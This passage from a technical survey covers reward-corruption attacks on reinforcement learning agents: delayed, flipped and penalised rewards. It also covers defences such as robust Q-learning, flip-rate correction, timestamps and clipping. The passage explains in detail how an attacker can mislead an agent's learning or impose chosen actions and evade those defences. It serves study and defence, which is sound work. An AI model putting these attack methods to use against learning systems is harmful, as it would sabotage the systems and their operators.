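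More knowledge does not always make an attack better. Xu and Singh compared their penalties with an earlier white-box attack on PPO in a simulated swimming task. They had to adapt their attack to the other method's limits, but it was about as effective and ran about 50 times faster. The target policies always chose the same action, so the test doesn't show whether the extra knowledge would help with more complicated targets.

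## Delaying true rewards instead of changing them

All the reward attacks described so far replace true rewards with false ones. *Reward Delay Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Sarkar, Feng and colleagues, 2022) studies an attacker who can delay rewards but not falsify them. Because the rewards arrive late, a DQN stores them with the wrong states and actions.

An attacker can delay rewards when a machine has to calculate them itself. A car learning to stay in its lane, for example, might calculate its reward from camera images and GPS readings. ROS 2, a software framework for robots, runs such calculations through an executor, which decides which function runs next, as *A Survey of Real-Time Support, Analysis, and Advancements in ROS 2* (2026) explains. Sarkar and colleagues assume that the attacker has replaced the executor and can postpone the reward calculation without altering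 its result. They also assume that the attacker can read the agent's memory, and therefore its Q-values, through indirect leaks such as cache activity. Writing to that memory is much harder because the operating system isolates processes from one another.

### Five late rewards

In the version of Pong used in *Vulnerability of Deep Reinforcement Learning to Policy Induction Attacks* (2017), the agent gets +1 for winning, −1 for losing and 0 while play continues. Suppose all rewards before step 1 were 0, and the agent wins a point at step 2 and loses one at step 5 (real rallies last longer). The attacker delays every reward by three steps.

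| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Reward received | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Change | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0 | +2 |

At step 5 the agent has just lost a point but receives +1, as if the attacker had flipped the sign. The −1 arrives at step 8 and penalizes whatever the agent is doing then.

If the agent receives at step $t$ the reward from step $t-k$, the change is

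$$c_t = r_{t-k} - r_t$$

A delay changes the reward at each step by at most the difference between the highest and lowest true rewards. It is therefore a bounded corruption with $\Delta$ equal to that difference, which is 2 in Pong. The lower threshold from the five-state chain offers no protection against a change of this size, because with $\gamma = 0.99$ it would require action gaps above 400, and a whole game of Pong is worth at most 21 points either way.

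A check on reward size cannot detect the attack, because every delayed reward is a value that the environment normally produces. The long-run average reward also stays the same unless the attacker discards some rewards. The outlier filter from the wireless experiment would therefore accept delayed rewards as often as punctual ones.

### What the attacker learns from

The attacker stores recent rewards and chooses which one to release at each step. In the main experiments, no reward could be more than 8 steps late. Sarkar and colleagues consider two settings. If the agent makes no checks, the attacker may release rewards in any order and discard some. If the agent rejects rewards that arrive out of sequence, each released reward must be newer than the last, so releasing a reward means giving up all the older ones still stored.

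The attacker wants the victim agent either to earn a low return or to take particular actions in particular states. It can tell whether it has succeeded only at the end of training, too late to guide each choice. Sarkar and colleagues therefore give the attacker a substitute signal at every step and train a second DQN on it while the victim learns.

For a low return, the signal is

$$-\sum_a \tilde\pi_{t+1}(s_t,a)\,Q_t(s_t,a)$$

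Here $Q_t$ denotes the victim's current Q-values, and $\tilde\pi_{t+1}$ is a softmax policy based on predicted values of the victim's next Q-values. The attacker predicts these by updating a copy of the victim's network on the latest transitions with their released rewards. The prediction is approximate because the victim's real update uses a random batch from its buffer.

Suppose two actions have Q-values of 2 and 0. If the released reward leaves them unchanged, the softmax policy takes the better action 88% of the time and the signal is −1.76. If the released reward makes the two values equal, the signal rises to −1. So the attacker learns to turn the victim away from the actions the victim currently rates highest. But the signal is based on the victim's current estimates even when they are wrong, so once the victim prefers a bad action, the attacker gains by moving it back towards a good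 one. Sarkar and colleagues accept this because they want to stop successive Q-values from agreeing, which should make learning fail.

For a target action, the attacker receives +1 if the predicted update raises the probability that the softmax policy gives to that action, and −1 if the update lowers it. An increase from 0.30 to 0.31 earns the same +1 as an increase from 0.30 to 0.60.

Sarkar and colleagues also propose a simple rule for imposing actions that requires no training. In a target state, the attacker releases the highest reward in the store if the victim's greedy action is the target action, and the lowest one otherwise. In all other states, it releases a reward at random. As written, the rule depends on the greedy action even when the victim explores and takes a different action, so it can reward the wrong one.

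### Lowering the return

The experiments used Pong and Breakout, a game in which the player bounces a ball to knock out bricks. Both the victim and the attacker were double DQNs with the dueling architecture. Sarkar and colleagues compared the learned attack with two naive ones. One released a random reward from the store at each step, and the other delayed every reward by the full 8 steps. After each training episode, they measured the victim's score in test episodes.

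All the attacks brought the score close to −21 in Pong and close to 0 in Breakout, and the learned attack was hardly better than the naive ones. Raising the limit from 8 steps to 16 made very little difference. The attacks also worked on networks that had already learned to play, whose scores fell roughly exponentially as training continued, even under the naive attacks.

These scores were so low that one attack could hardly do better than another. According to *Noisy Networks for Exploration* (2017), random play scores −21 in Pong and 2 in Breakout, while a trained dueling network scores 21 and 200. The attacked agents therefore played no better than chance, and the learned attack might still have an advantage that could not be measured in these games.

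### Why a fixed delay can do so much damage

It is surprising that a fixed delay was enough, because such a delay does not change the ranking of policies if we ignore rewards cut off by the end of an episode. A delay of $k$ steps then multiplies every policy's discounted return by $\gamma^k$, which is 0.92 for $\gamma = 0.99$ and a delay of 8 steps.

*Markov decision processes with delays and asynchronous cost collection* (Katsikopoulos and Engelbrecht, 2003) shows that a decision process with constant or random delays is equivalent to one without delays but with a larger set of states. It does not matter when the agent collects a cost, as long as the cost is discounted properly. *RUDDER* (2018) also proves that moving all rewards to the end of the episode leaves the best policies unchanged, provided that each state's description includes additional information.

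A DQN usually lacks this information. Suppose one action in state A earns +1, another earns −1, and both lead to state B. If rewards arrive one step late, the agent receives 0 in A and then either +1 or −1 in B. Since B looks the same in both cases, the agent learns a single average value for it and passes that value back to both actions in A, which removes the action gap there. If the description of B included the previous action, the agent would learn a value of +1 for one version of B and −1 for the other. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the actions in A would then be worth 0.9 and −0.9, and the agent would choose correctly.

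DQNs that play Atari games often receive the last four frames as input, which would not show what happened eight steps earlier. Soon after a point in Pong, the screen looks much the same whoever won it, apart from the score. This may be why the fixed delay worked, although Sarkar and colleagues did not investigate the cause.

Late rewards harm other learners much less. In *An empirical investigation of the challenges of real-world reinforcement learning*, Dulac-Arnold, Levine and colleagues (2020) delayed all rewards by a fixed number of steps in four simulated control tasks, with no attacker involved. They tested D4PG, an actor-critic algorithm, and DMPO, which improves its policy by giving more weight to better actions. Performance dropped significantly only when the delay approached 100 steps, except in the hardest task, a walking humanoid, where it degraded quickly. The researchers suggest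 that the agents could still connect most rewards to the actions that earned them.

The tasks probably helped too, because they reward the agent continuously for walking or balancing well. A reward from eight steps ago is therefore often close to the current one, whereas a point in Pong is rare and sudden. D4PG also adds up the rewards of several steps before it relies on an estimate of the next state's value, which can carry a late reward back past some of the states that look alike. The results of Sarkar and colleagues may therefore apply more to one-step Q-learning with sparse rewards than to deep reinforcement learning in general.

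### Imposing an action

In both games, the attacker wanted the agent to stay still. The target states were those in which a network trained without an attack would have moved. Sarkar and colleagues measured how often the agent stayed still when it reached one of these states.

The learned attack and the simple rule both succeeded much more often than the naive attacks. The learned attack improved as training went on, while the naive ones stayed at chance level or, in Pong, declined slightly. The survey by Wu and colleagues puts success at 75% of target states, but the original paper, by Sarkar and colleagues, plots the success rates without stating them in the text.

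Imposing an action is harder than lowering the return because the attacker has to deliver the right reward at the right step, using only rewards the agent has recently earned. If someone scores a point every 50 steps and the attacker can hold the resulting reward for 8, the attacker has a nonzero reward to deliver only about a sixth of the time. The rest of the time, the agent gets 0 whatever it does.

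Another difficulty in Breakout is that the attacker has no negative rewards with which to punish movement, at least in the version that *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020) describes, where the reward is 1 when the player scores and 0 otherwise. An agent that stays still also scores few points, so a successful attack would leave the attacker fewer rewards to delay. But a scarcity of rewards cannot be the whole explanation, because doubling the maximum delay to 16 steps should have made it less severe, yet the success rates stayed the same in both games.

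### Would time stamps prevent the attack?

Sarkar and colleagues tested the order-preserving setting to see how much a basic use of time stamps would help. The attacker waits until the store holds 8 rewards, discards some of the oldest, and releases the rest in order. The drop index, which is at most 4, determines how many it discards. The baseline chooses the drop index at random.

Checking the order hardly protected the agent. The learned attack lowered the score in Pong to about −20 and kept the score in Breakout far below normal. This time it did noticeably more damage than its baseline, and the gap grew during training. It also made the agent take the target action more often than the baseline did. An order check is not enough because rewards can arrive in their original order and still mislead the agent, as in the five-reward example, where it receives +1 for losing a point.

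A stricter use of time stamps might work better. If every reward carries the time of the event that earned it, the agent can pair it with the transition from the same time. The agent would keep each transition out of the replay buffer until the matching reward arrived, at most 8 steps later. That wait would be negligible with a buffer of a million transitions, and a pure delay would no longer affect what the agent learns. Sarkar and colleagues did not test this defence, so their results show only that checking the order is insufficient.

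Matching would not stop the attacker from discarding rewards. If the attacker discarded every +1 in Pong and the agent threw away the incomplete transitions, the agent would never learn the value of winning a point. However, the missing rewards would be easy to notice, because every step should return one.

The time stamp also has to record when the sensors took their measurements, because a stamp added when the delayed calculation runs will be late as well. Even a stamp from the sensor may be false, as Shahriar, Al Barat and colleagues (2025) found for self-driving cars in *Temporal Misalignment Attacks against Multimodal Perception in Autonomous Driving*. The protocol that synchronises a car's clocks has no built-in cryptographic authentication, a hacked sensor unit can attach a false time to genuine data, and ROS does not by default enforce strong checks on who sent a message.

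In one of their examples, the attacker changes the timestamp on a laser scan from 163 to 183 milliseconds, so the car combines the scan with the wrong camera image. Delaying the laser data by one frame reduced a standard measure of car-detection accuracy by up to 88.5%. They did not study rewards, but a reward calculated from the same sensors would depend on the same clocks and messages.

Sarkar and colleagues expect that reliable protection will often need hardware that keeps states and rewards synchronised. They also raise the possibility of learners that depend less on exact timing. Mondal and Aggarwal (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning with Delayed, Composite, and Partially Anonymous Reward*, provide such a learner for small tabular problems. In their setting, rewards arrive late and in pieces, and the learner observes which state each amount belongs to but not which action earned it.

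The learner keeps to one action per state for a whole stretch of training, so most of the reward that arrives for a state comes from that action. Reward left over from earlier stretches causes a limited error, which matters less as the number of visits grows. The delay therefore adds a term to the upper bound on the learner's total loss, and that term does not grow with the length of training. The proof assumes that the rewards eventually arrive and that nobody chooses the delays to mislead the learner. Mondal and Aggarwal call the problem "notoriously difficult to analyze" when rewards carry no label at all.

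### Delays compared with flips

No experiment compares delayed and flipped rewards on the same learner in the same game. Wang and colleagues tested randomly altered rewards on Atari games, but the Atari scores they tabulate are for PPO, not a DQN, and the five games don't include Pong or Breakout. Comparing final scores in Pong would reveal little anyway, because a perfect learner whose rewards were all flipped would try to lose every point and score −21, the same as an agent that has learned nothing.

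CartPole and MountainCar give the same reward at every step, so exchanging rewards between steps would change nothing, while flipping them all would reverse the best policy. Delaying rewards could do harm there only if the attacker discarded rewards and the agent counted them as 0.

The grid world of Majadas and colleagues is the opposite case, because the only nonzero reward comes on the last step of an episode. Delaying it by one step would push it past the end of the episode, so the agent would receive 0 for reaching any goal. Random flips would need a $p$ of 0.5 to bring the average down to 0. A range check would catch flips in the grid world or in Breakout, but it would not catch a delayed reward.

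## Q-learning designed to withstand corrupted rewards

A time stamp can match a late reward to the right action, but it can't show whether the reward is true. To deal with false rewards, Maity and Mitra designed a version of tabular Q-learning that compares each reward with earlier ones for the same action in the same state. Other defences estimate how often rewards are wrong and correct for the errors, or limit the size of the rewards.

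### How far a few false rewards can move the estimates

In Maity and Mitra's 2024 model, the agent receives a reward and a next state for every state-action pair in each round. With probability $\varepsilon$, the attacker replaces that round's rewards with arbitrary numbers.

In their earlier example, the attacker sometimes replaces a reward of $d$ for the better action with $-C$. Ordinary Q-learning then converges to a value for that action that is too low by

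$$\varepsilon\,(C + d)$$

With $d = 1$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, a false reward of size 29 lowers this value by 3, and one of size 1,000 lowers it by 100.1. Since $C$ has no limit, the error can be arbitrarily large, however rarely the attacker acts.

### A trimmed average of past rewards

The robust algorithm stores all the rewards it has received for each state and action. Before each update, it estimates the true average reward as follows:

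1. It splits the stored rewards into two halves.
2. It sorts the first half and picks two cut-offs, one a share $\zeta$ of the way up the list and the other a share $1-\zeta$.
3. It moves every reward in the second half that lies outside the cut-offs to the nearer cut-off, then takes the average.
4. If the average is still implausibly large, it reduces it to a preset threshold.

The agent then updates its Q-table as usual, with this estimate in place of the latest reward.

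Suppose the true rewards average about 1, the attacker has inserted a −50 into each half, and $\zeta = 0.2$. The first half, once sorted, is

$$-50,\ 0.8,\ 0.9,\ 0.9,\ 1.0,\ 1.0,\ 1.1,\ 1.1,\ 1.2,\ 1.3$$

The second and eighth values give cut-offs of 0.8 and 1.1. If the second half is

$$0.9,\ 1.0,\ 1.2,\ -50,\ 1.0,\ 1.1,\ 0.8,\ 1.0,\ 0.9,\ 1.1$$

the algorithm raises −50 to 0.8 and lowers 1.2 to 1.1, and the average is 0.97. The ordinary average of all 20 rewards is −4.1.

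The last step applies a threshold because the trimmed average is accurate only with high probability. Without the threshold, a single extreme estimate from a rare failure could disrupt the whole table.

The real algorithm trims much more heavily than this example. With $M$ stored rewards and a permitted failure probability $\delta_1$ for each estimate, it sets

$$\zeta = 8\varepsilon + \frac{24\,\ln(4/\delta_1)}{M}$$

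The lower cut-off lies below the upper one only if $\zeta$ is less than 0.5, so $\varepsilon$ must be below 1/16. In a task with 10 state-action pairs, 100,000 rounds and an overall failure probability of 5%, bringing $\zeta$ below 0.5 takes about 1,080 rewards per pair at $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and about 4,500 at $\varepsilon = 0.05$. The proof nevertheless uses the estimate after only 38 rewards, so its constants should not be taken literally.

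### What the guarantee says

Maity and Mitra prove that, with high probability, the largest error in the Q-table after $T$ rounds is at most of the order of

$$\frac{\bar r}{(1-\gamma)^{5/2}\sqrt{T}} + \frac{\bar r\sqrt{\varepsilon}}{1-\gamma}$$

where $\bar r$ is the largest possible true reward and logarithmic factors are left out. The first term also applies without an attack and shrinks as training continues. The second remains, but it does not depend on the size of the false rewards.

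The second term has the same form as the limit $\Delta/(1-\gamma)$ from the five-state chain. In effect, the algorithm reduces an attack of unlimited size to one bounded by about $\bar r\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ per step, times a constant of at least 1. That bound can still be too large to protect the greedy policy. The lower threshold in the chain was 0.0069, so even with a constant of 1, the theory guarantees the best policy only if $\varepsilon$ is below 0.005%.

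The guarantee requires a finite table, fresh samples of every action in every round, and advance knowledge of $\varepsilon$ and of limits on the rewards. Maity and Mitra report no experiments in the 2024 paper.

*Corruption-Tolerant Asynchronous Q-Learning with Near-Optimal Rates* proves an earlier conjecture that no algorithm can avoid the $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ term. To see why, suppose $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and the agent receives a reward of 10 on 1% of visits and 0 otherwise. The true reward may always be 0, with the attacker inserting the tens, or the tens may be genuine, with the attacker inserting only rewards that follow the same pattern. The true average is 0 in the first case and 0.1 in the second, and no amount of data can distinguish the two cases.

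This argument depends on the true rewards being noisy. The paper points out that if an action in a given state always earns the same true reward, the agent can recover that reward exactly by taking the median of its past rewards there, provided that fewer than half are false. In CartPole, where every true reward is 1, the median of 21 rewards would be wrong 2.6% of the time under random flips with $p = 0.3$, while the average reward would settle at 0.4.

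### Learning from one action at a time

A real agent observes the result of only the action it takes. *Corruption-Tolerant Asynchronous Q-Learning* adapts robust Q-learning to this case. The learner waits until it has probably visited every state-action pair often enough, and it replaces implausible estimates with 0. A variant needs no advance knowledge of the size or variance of the rewards, because its threshold for implausible estimates grows over time.

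In this version, the corruption term is also divided by $\lambda_{\min}$, the share of steps the learner spends on its least-visited state-action pair. With 100 equally visited pairs, $\gamma = 0.9$, $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and rewards of at most 1, the term is about 100 times a constant. The bound is useless in this case, since no true value can exceed 10.

*Robust Asynchronous Q-Learning under Reward and State Corruption via Batching* (Maity and Mitra, 2026) removes this factor. The learner collects a long batch of experience, computes a robust average for every pair, and then updates the table once. In the same example, the term falls to about 1 times a constant. The method also tolerates some false reports of the next state.

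They tested it in a grid world with $\gamma = 0.5$ and average rewards of at most 10. They replaced between 0.1% and 1% of rewards with −1,000,000. Corrupting even 0.1% of rewards lowers the average reward by about 1,000 and the values that ordinary Q-learning converges to by about 2,000. No true value exceeds 20. The robust learner's estimates stayed close to the true values.

The test measured errors in the Q-values, not how much reward either learner earned. The attacker corrupted the rewards for all actions at the same rate, so every Q-value fell by about the same amount on average. Ordinary Q-learning would probably still have chosen badly, because rewards of −1,000,000 arriving at random make its estimates extremely noisy.

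The 2025 paper also reports simulations in four small environments, including FrozenLake and Taxi, in which ordinary Q-learning made large errors and the robust versions came close to the true values. All of these learners used tables. Extending the method to a DQN is difficult because the exact same state may never occur twice, which leaves no set of past rewards to compare. The paper leaves function approximation, which includes neural networks, to future work.

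### Correcting rewards for the flip rate

Wang and colleagues developed a correction that works with neural networks. The agent estimates how often each reward level appears as another and rescales the rewards it receives so that they are correct on average, without looking for false ones.

For a flip with probability $p$, the agent needs a corrected value $f(r)$ to use when it sees $r$, and another, $f(-r)$, to use when it sees $-r$. They must give the right average whichever reward is true:

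$$(1-p)\,f(r) + p\,f(-r) = r$$
$$p\,f(r) + (1-p)\,f(-r) = -r$$

Adding the equations gives $f(-r) = -f(r)$. Substituting this into the first gives

$$f(r) = \frac{r}{1-2p}$$

When there are more than two reward levels, the agent uses a confusion matrix $C$, whose entry $C_{ij}$ is the probability that level $i$ appears as level $j$. If $R$ is the list of true levels, the corrected values are $C^{-1}R$. Wang and colleagues prove that tabular Q-learning with these values converges to the true Q-values if $C$ is invertible and the agent knows it.

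The correction makes individual rewards noisier, especially near $p = 0.5$. The table shows the effect on a true reward of 1.

| Flip probability $p$ | Multiplier $1/(1-2p)$ | Variance after correction |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.25 | 0.56 |
| 0.3 | 2.5 | 5.25 |
| 0.45 | 10 | 99 |
| 0.49 | 50 | 2,499 |
| 0.51 | −50 | 2,499 |
| 0.7 | −2.5 | 5.25 |

The correction is undefined when the flip rate is exactly 0.5, and near 0.5 a small error in the estimated rate can be very harmful. An agent that estimates 0.51 when the true rate is 0.49 multiplies every reward by −50 and learns the worst policy. The agent would need about 2,500 rewards whose true values it knew to reduce the standard error of its estimate to 0.01.

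When all rewards are equally likely to be flipped and the flip probability is below 0.5, correcting for the flips multiplies all rewards by the same positive number. This does not change which policy is best or reduce the number of visits the agent needs to identify it. The correction is most useful when the flip probability is above 0.5, because it then reverses the signs back, or when some reward levels change more often than others.

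### When flips depend on the state or the action

Using a single confusion matrix means assuming that a given reward level is equally likely to change in every state and for every action. Suppose two actions both earn 1, but the first also leads to a later reward of 0.4. If the attacker flips the first action's immediate reward to -1 with $p = 0.25$, its expected total falls from 1.4 to 0.9, and the second action looks better. An agent that tries both actions equally often and pools their immediate rewards would estimate a flip rate of 0.125 and multiply every reward by 1.33. The expected totals become 1.2 and 1.33, so the agent still chooses the second action, which is worse under the true rewards.

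Wang and colleagues suggest keeping a separate matrix for each state. That would help if the flip rate varied between states, but not in this example, where it varies between actions in the same state. A separate matrix for each action would solve the problem, though each would have less data. The upper bound on the number of samples also depends on the state with the least reliable rewards, so a single state with a flip rate near $p = 0.5$ can make the bound very large.

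To estimate the rates, the agent takes a majority vote among the rewards it has seen for each state and action, treats the winner as true, and counts how often the others occur. This requires the true rewards to be noise-free. A tabular agent that relies on the vote could use the winning reward directly, which would avoid the extra variance and handle flips that depend on the action. The matrix is more useful for a network, because it pools evidence from many states that the agent has visited only a few times.

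### Results on DQNs

Wang and colleagues tested this in CartPole. The DQN still estimated Q-values with a network, but sorted states into 80 cells for the vote. The table compares the correction with a simpler method that replaces rewards with a running average. Scores are out of 200.

| Flip probability | Learner | Averaging | Correction | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | DQN | 181.9 | 200.0 | 199.3 |
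| | Dueling DQN | 187.4 | 185.6 | 186.5 |
| 0.3 | DQN | 182.7 | 186.7 | 188.4 |
| | Dueling DQN | 177.6 | 200.0 | 198.2 |
| 0.7 | DQN | 15.6 | 189.3 | 195.9 |
| | Dueling DQN | 14.7 | 191.3 | 194.2 |

Averaging reduces noise but leaves the average reward negative at $p = 0.7$, so the agent still learns to drop the pole. The correction raised the scores from below 20 to about 190. The gains at $p = 0.1$ and $p = 0.3$ are smaller and less consistent, and each figure comes from only three runs. Some of the improvement may come from less random exploration under the agents' Boltzmann rule.

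The success at a flip rate of 0.7 is puzzling because about 70% of the rewards in each cell are −1. A majority vote should therefore pick −1 as the true reward, and the correction should then preserve the attacker's version. Yet the agents recovered, and in Wang and colleagues' plots the estimated rates approach the true ones even at 0.9. The paper does not explain why. Perhaps the implementation used the fact that true rewards in CartPole are always +1. A defender without that knowledge could not tell a flip rate of 0.7 from one of 0.3 with the opposite true reward.

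These experiments date from 2018. *The Distributional Reward Critic Framework for Reinforcement Learning Under Perturbed Rewards* (2024) extends the confusion matrix to continuous rewards by dividing their range into equal intervals. With four intervals between −1 and 1, for example, a reward of 0.7 falls into the highest interval and its flipped value, −0.7, into the lowest. Wang and colleagues had also divided continuous rewards into intervals, but in the later model the false reward can take any value within its interval, not just a single representative value.

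### What clipping can and cannot do

Reward clipping needs no estimates and works well against very large changes. If an attacker replaces 0.1% of rewards with −1,000,000 and the agent clips them to the range from −1 to 1, the average reward falls by at most 0.002 instead of about 1,000.

Maity and Mitra's 2026 paper proves a general version of this. If the true rewards lie in a known range, clipping false ones to that range and averaging gives an error proportional to $\varepsilon$, not $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$. At $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and a range of width 2, corruption moves the clipped average by at most 0.02, compared with 0.1 times a constant for the trimmed average. Clipping is therefore better for small $\varepsilon$ if the designer knows the range. The trimmed average becomes more useful if genuine rewards are occasionally very large.

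Clipping rewards to the usual range from −1 to 1 does not weaken a flip, but a tighter range can help if all the true rewards have the same sign. If a CartPole agent clips rewards to between 0 and 1, a flipped reward becomes 0 instead of −1, and the average reward per step is $1-p$ instead of $1-2p$. Balancing then remains the best policy at every $p$ below 1. The same range would keep the goals in the grid world worth reaching, and a range from −1 to 0 would keep short episodes best in MountainCar.

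Clipping rewards to a tight range also makes attacks with uneven flips harder, but does not prevent them. If two actions have immediate rewards of 1 and 0.6, the attacker must flip the better reward more than 40% of the time to reverse the agent's choice, compared with 20% without clipping. In Pong, the true rewards include both +1 and −1, so the range cannot be narrowed further.

### Penalties on chosen actions

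A penalty attacker can evade the robust averages by concentrating the corruption on one state and action. Suppose the attacker in CartPole subtracts 5 every time the agent pushes left in a certain state. This may affect only 1% of all rewards, but it makes every reward for that state and action −4. The median and the trimmed average are then both −4, and a majority vote would also select −4 as the true reward.

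Maity and Mitra's guarantees do not cover such an attack. In the 2024 model, the agent observes a reward for every action in every round, so corrupting 1% of the rounds corrupts at most 1% of the rewards for any action. In the 2026 model, the attacker chooses the false reward but can use it only at random times.

A long memory can even prolong the damage. If an attacker falsifies the first 100 rewards for an action and then stops, the median stays false until the agent has seen more than 100 true ones. An ordinary table-based learner with a learning rate of 0.1 removes 90% of the error after taking the action 22 more times. If the agent now takes that action on only 5% of its visits to the state, the median needs about 2,000 visits and the ordinary learner about 440. Wang and colleagues limit how many old rewards the agent keeps, which would shorten the delay.

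Clipping does better here. In MountainCar, Xu and colleagues' penalty of 2.5 turns a reward of −1 into −3.5, but clipping to the range from −1 to 1 restores it to −1, so the attack has no effect. In CartPole, the same range reduces a penalty of 5 to 2, which may still be enough for the attack to work. With a range from 0 to 1, a policy that balances the pole for 500 steps and incurs the penalty half the time still earns 250, far more than the 10 it could earn by dropping the pole at once.

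In MountainCar, the attacker could respond by adding bonuses instead, but that would use up the budget much faster. In LunarLander, clipping rewards to between −1 and 1 would penalise a crash about as much as a small loss of speed control, so the defence might do as much harm as the attack.

### Attackers who adapt

Maity and Mitra's 2024 guarantee holds against an attacker who knows the environment, sees everything the learner observes and chooses which rounds to corrupt. But the limit on corruption applies at every point in training, so with $\varepsilon = 0.01$ the attacker may corrupt at most 10 of the first 1,000 rounds.

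An early burst of flipped rewards breaks this rule. The 6,000 flips at the start of Xu and colleagues' Hopper runs made up only 1% of all rewards, but at least 1/16 of the rewards seen so far would be false through step 96,000.

A correction based on flip rates is vulnerable if the attacker changes those rates. Suppose the agent has learned that $p = 0.7$ and multiplies rewards by −2.5. If the attacker stops, the agent reverses every true reward until it updates its estimate. In a small table-based test, Wang and colleagues changed the error rates three times, waiting at least 10,000 steps before each change, and report that their method adjusted. But all the rates were 0.3 or lower, and an adaptive attacker could change them much faster.

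The attacker can also keep the overall flip rate constant and choose when to flip, as the wireless attacker does in *Trustworthy AI-Driven Dynamic Hybrid RIS*. Suppose half of all rewards come from good actions, and the attacker flips 60% of these but none of the others. The overall flip rate is 30%, so the agent multiplies every reward by 2.5. A good action with a true reward of 1 then receives an average reward of −0.5 after this correction.

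Clipping limits corrupted rewards no matter when the attacker changes them, but an adaptive attacker can still make harmful changes within the permitted range. In the five-state chain, raising the reward for hitting the wall from −0.1 to 0.05 makes staying there worth 0.5, compared with 0.385 for heading to the goal. Clipping to the exact range of true rewards, −0.1 to 1, would not remove this change.
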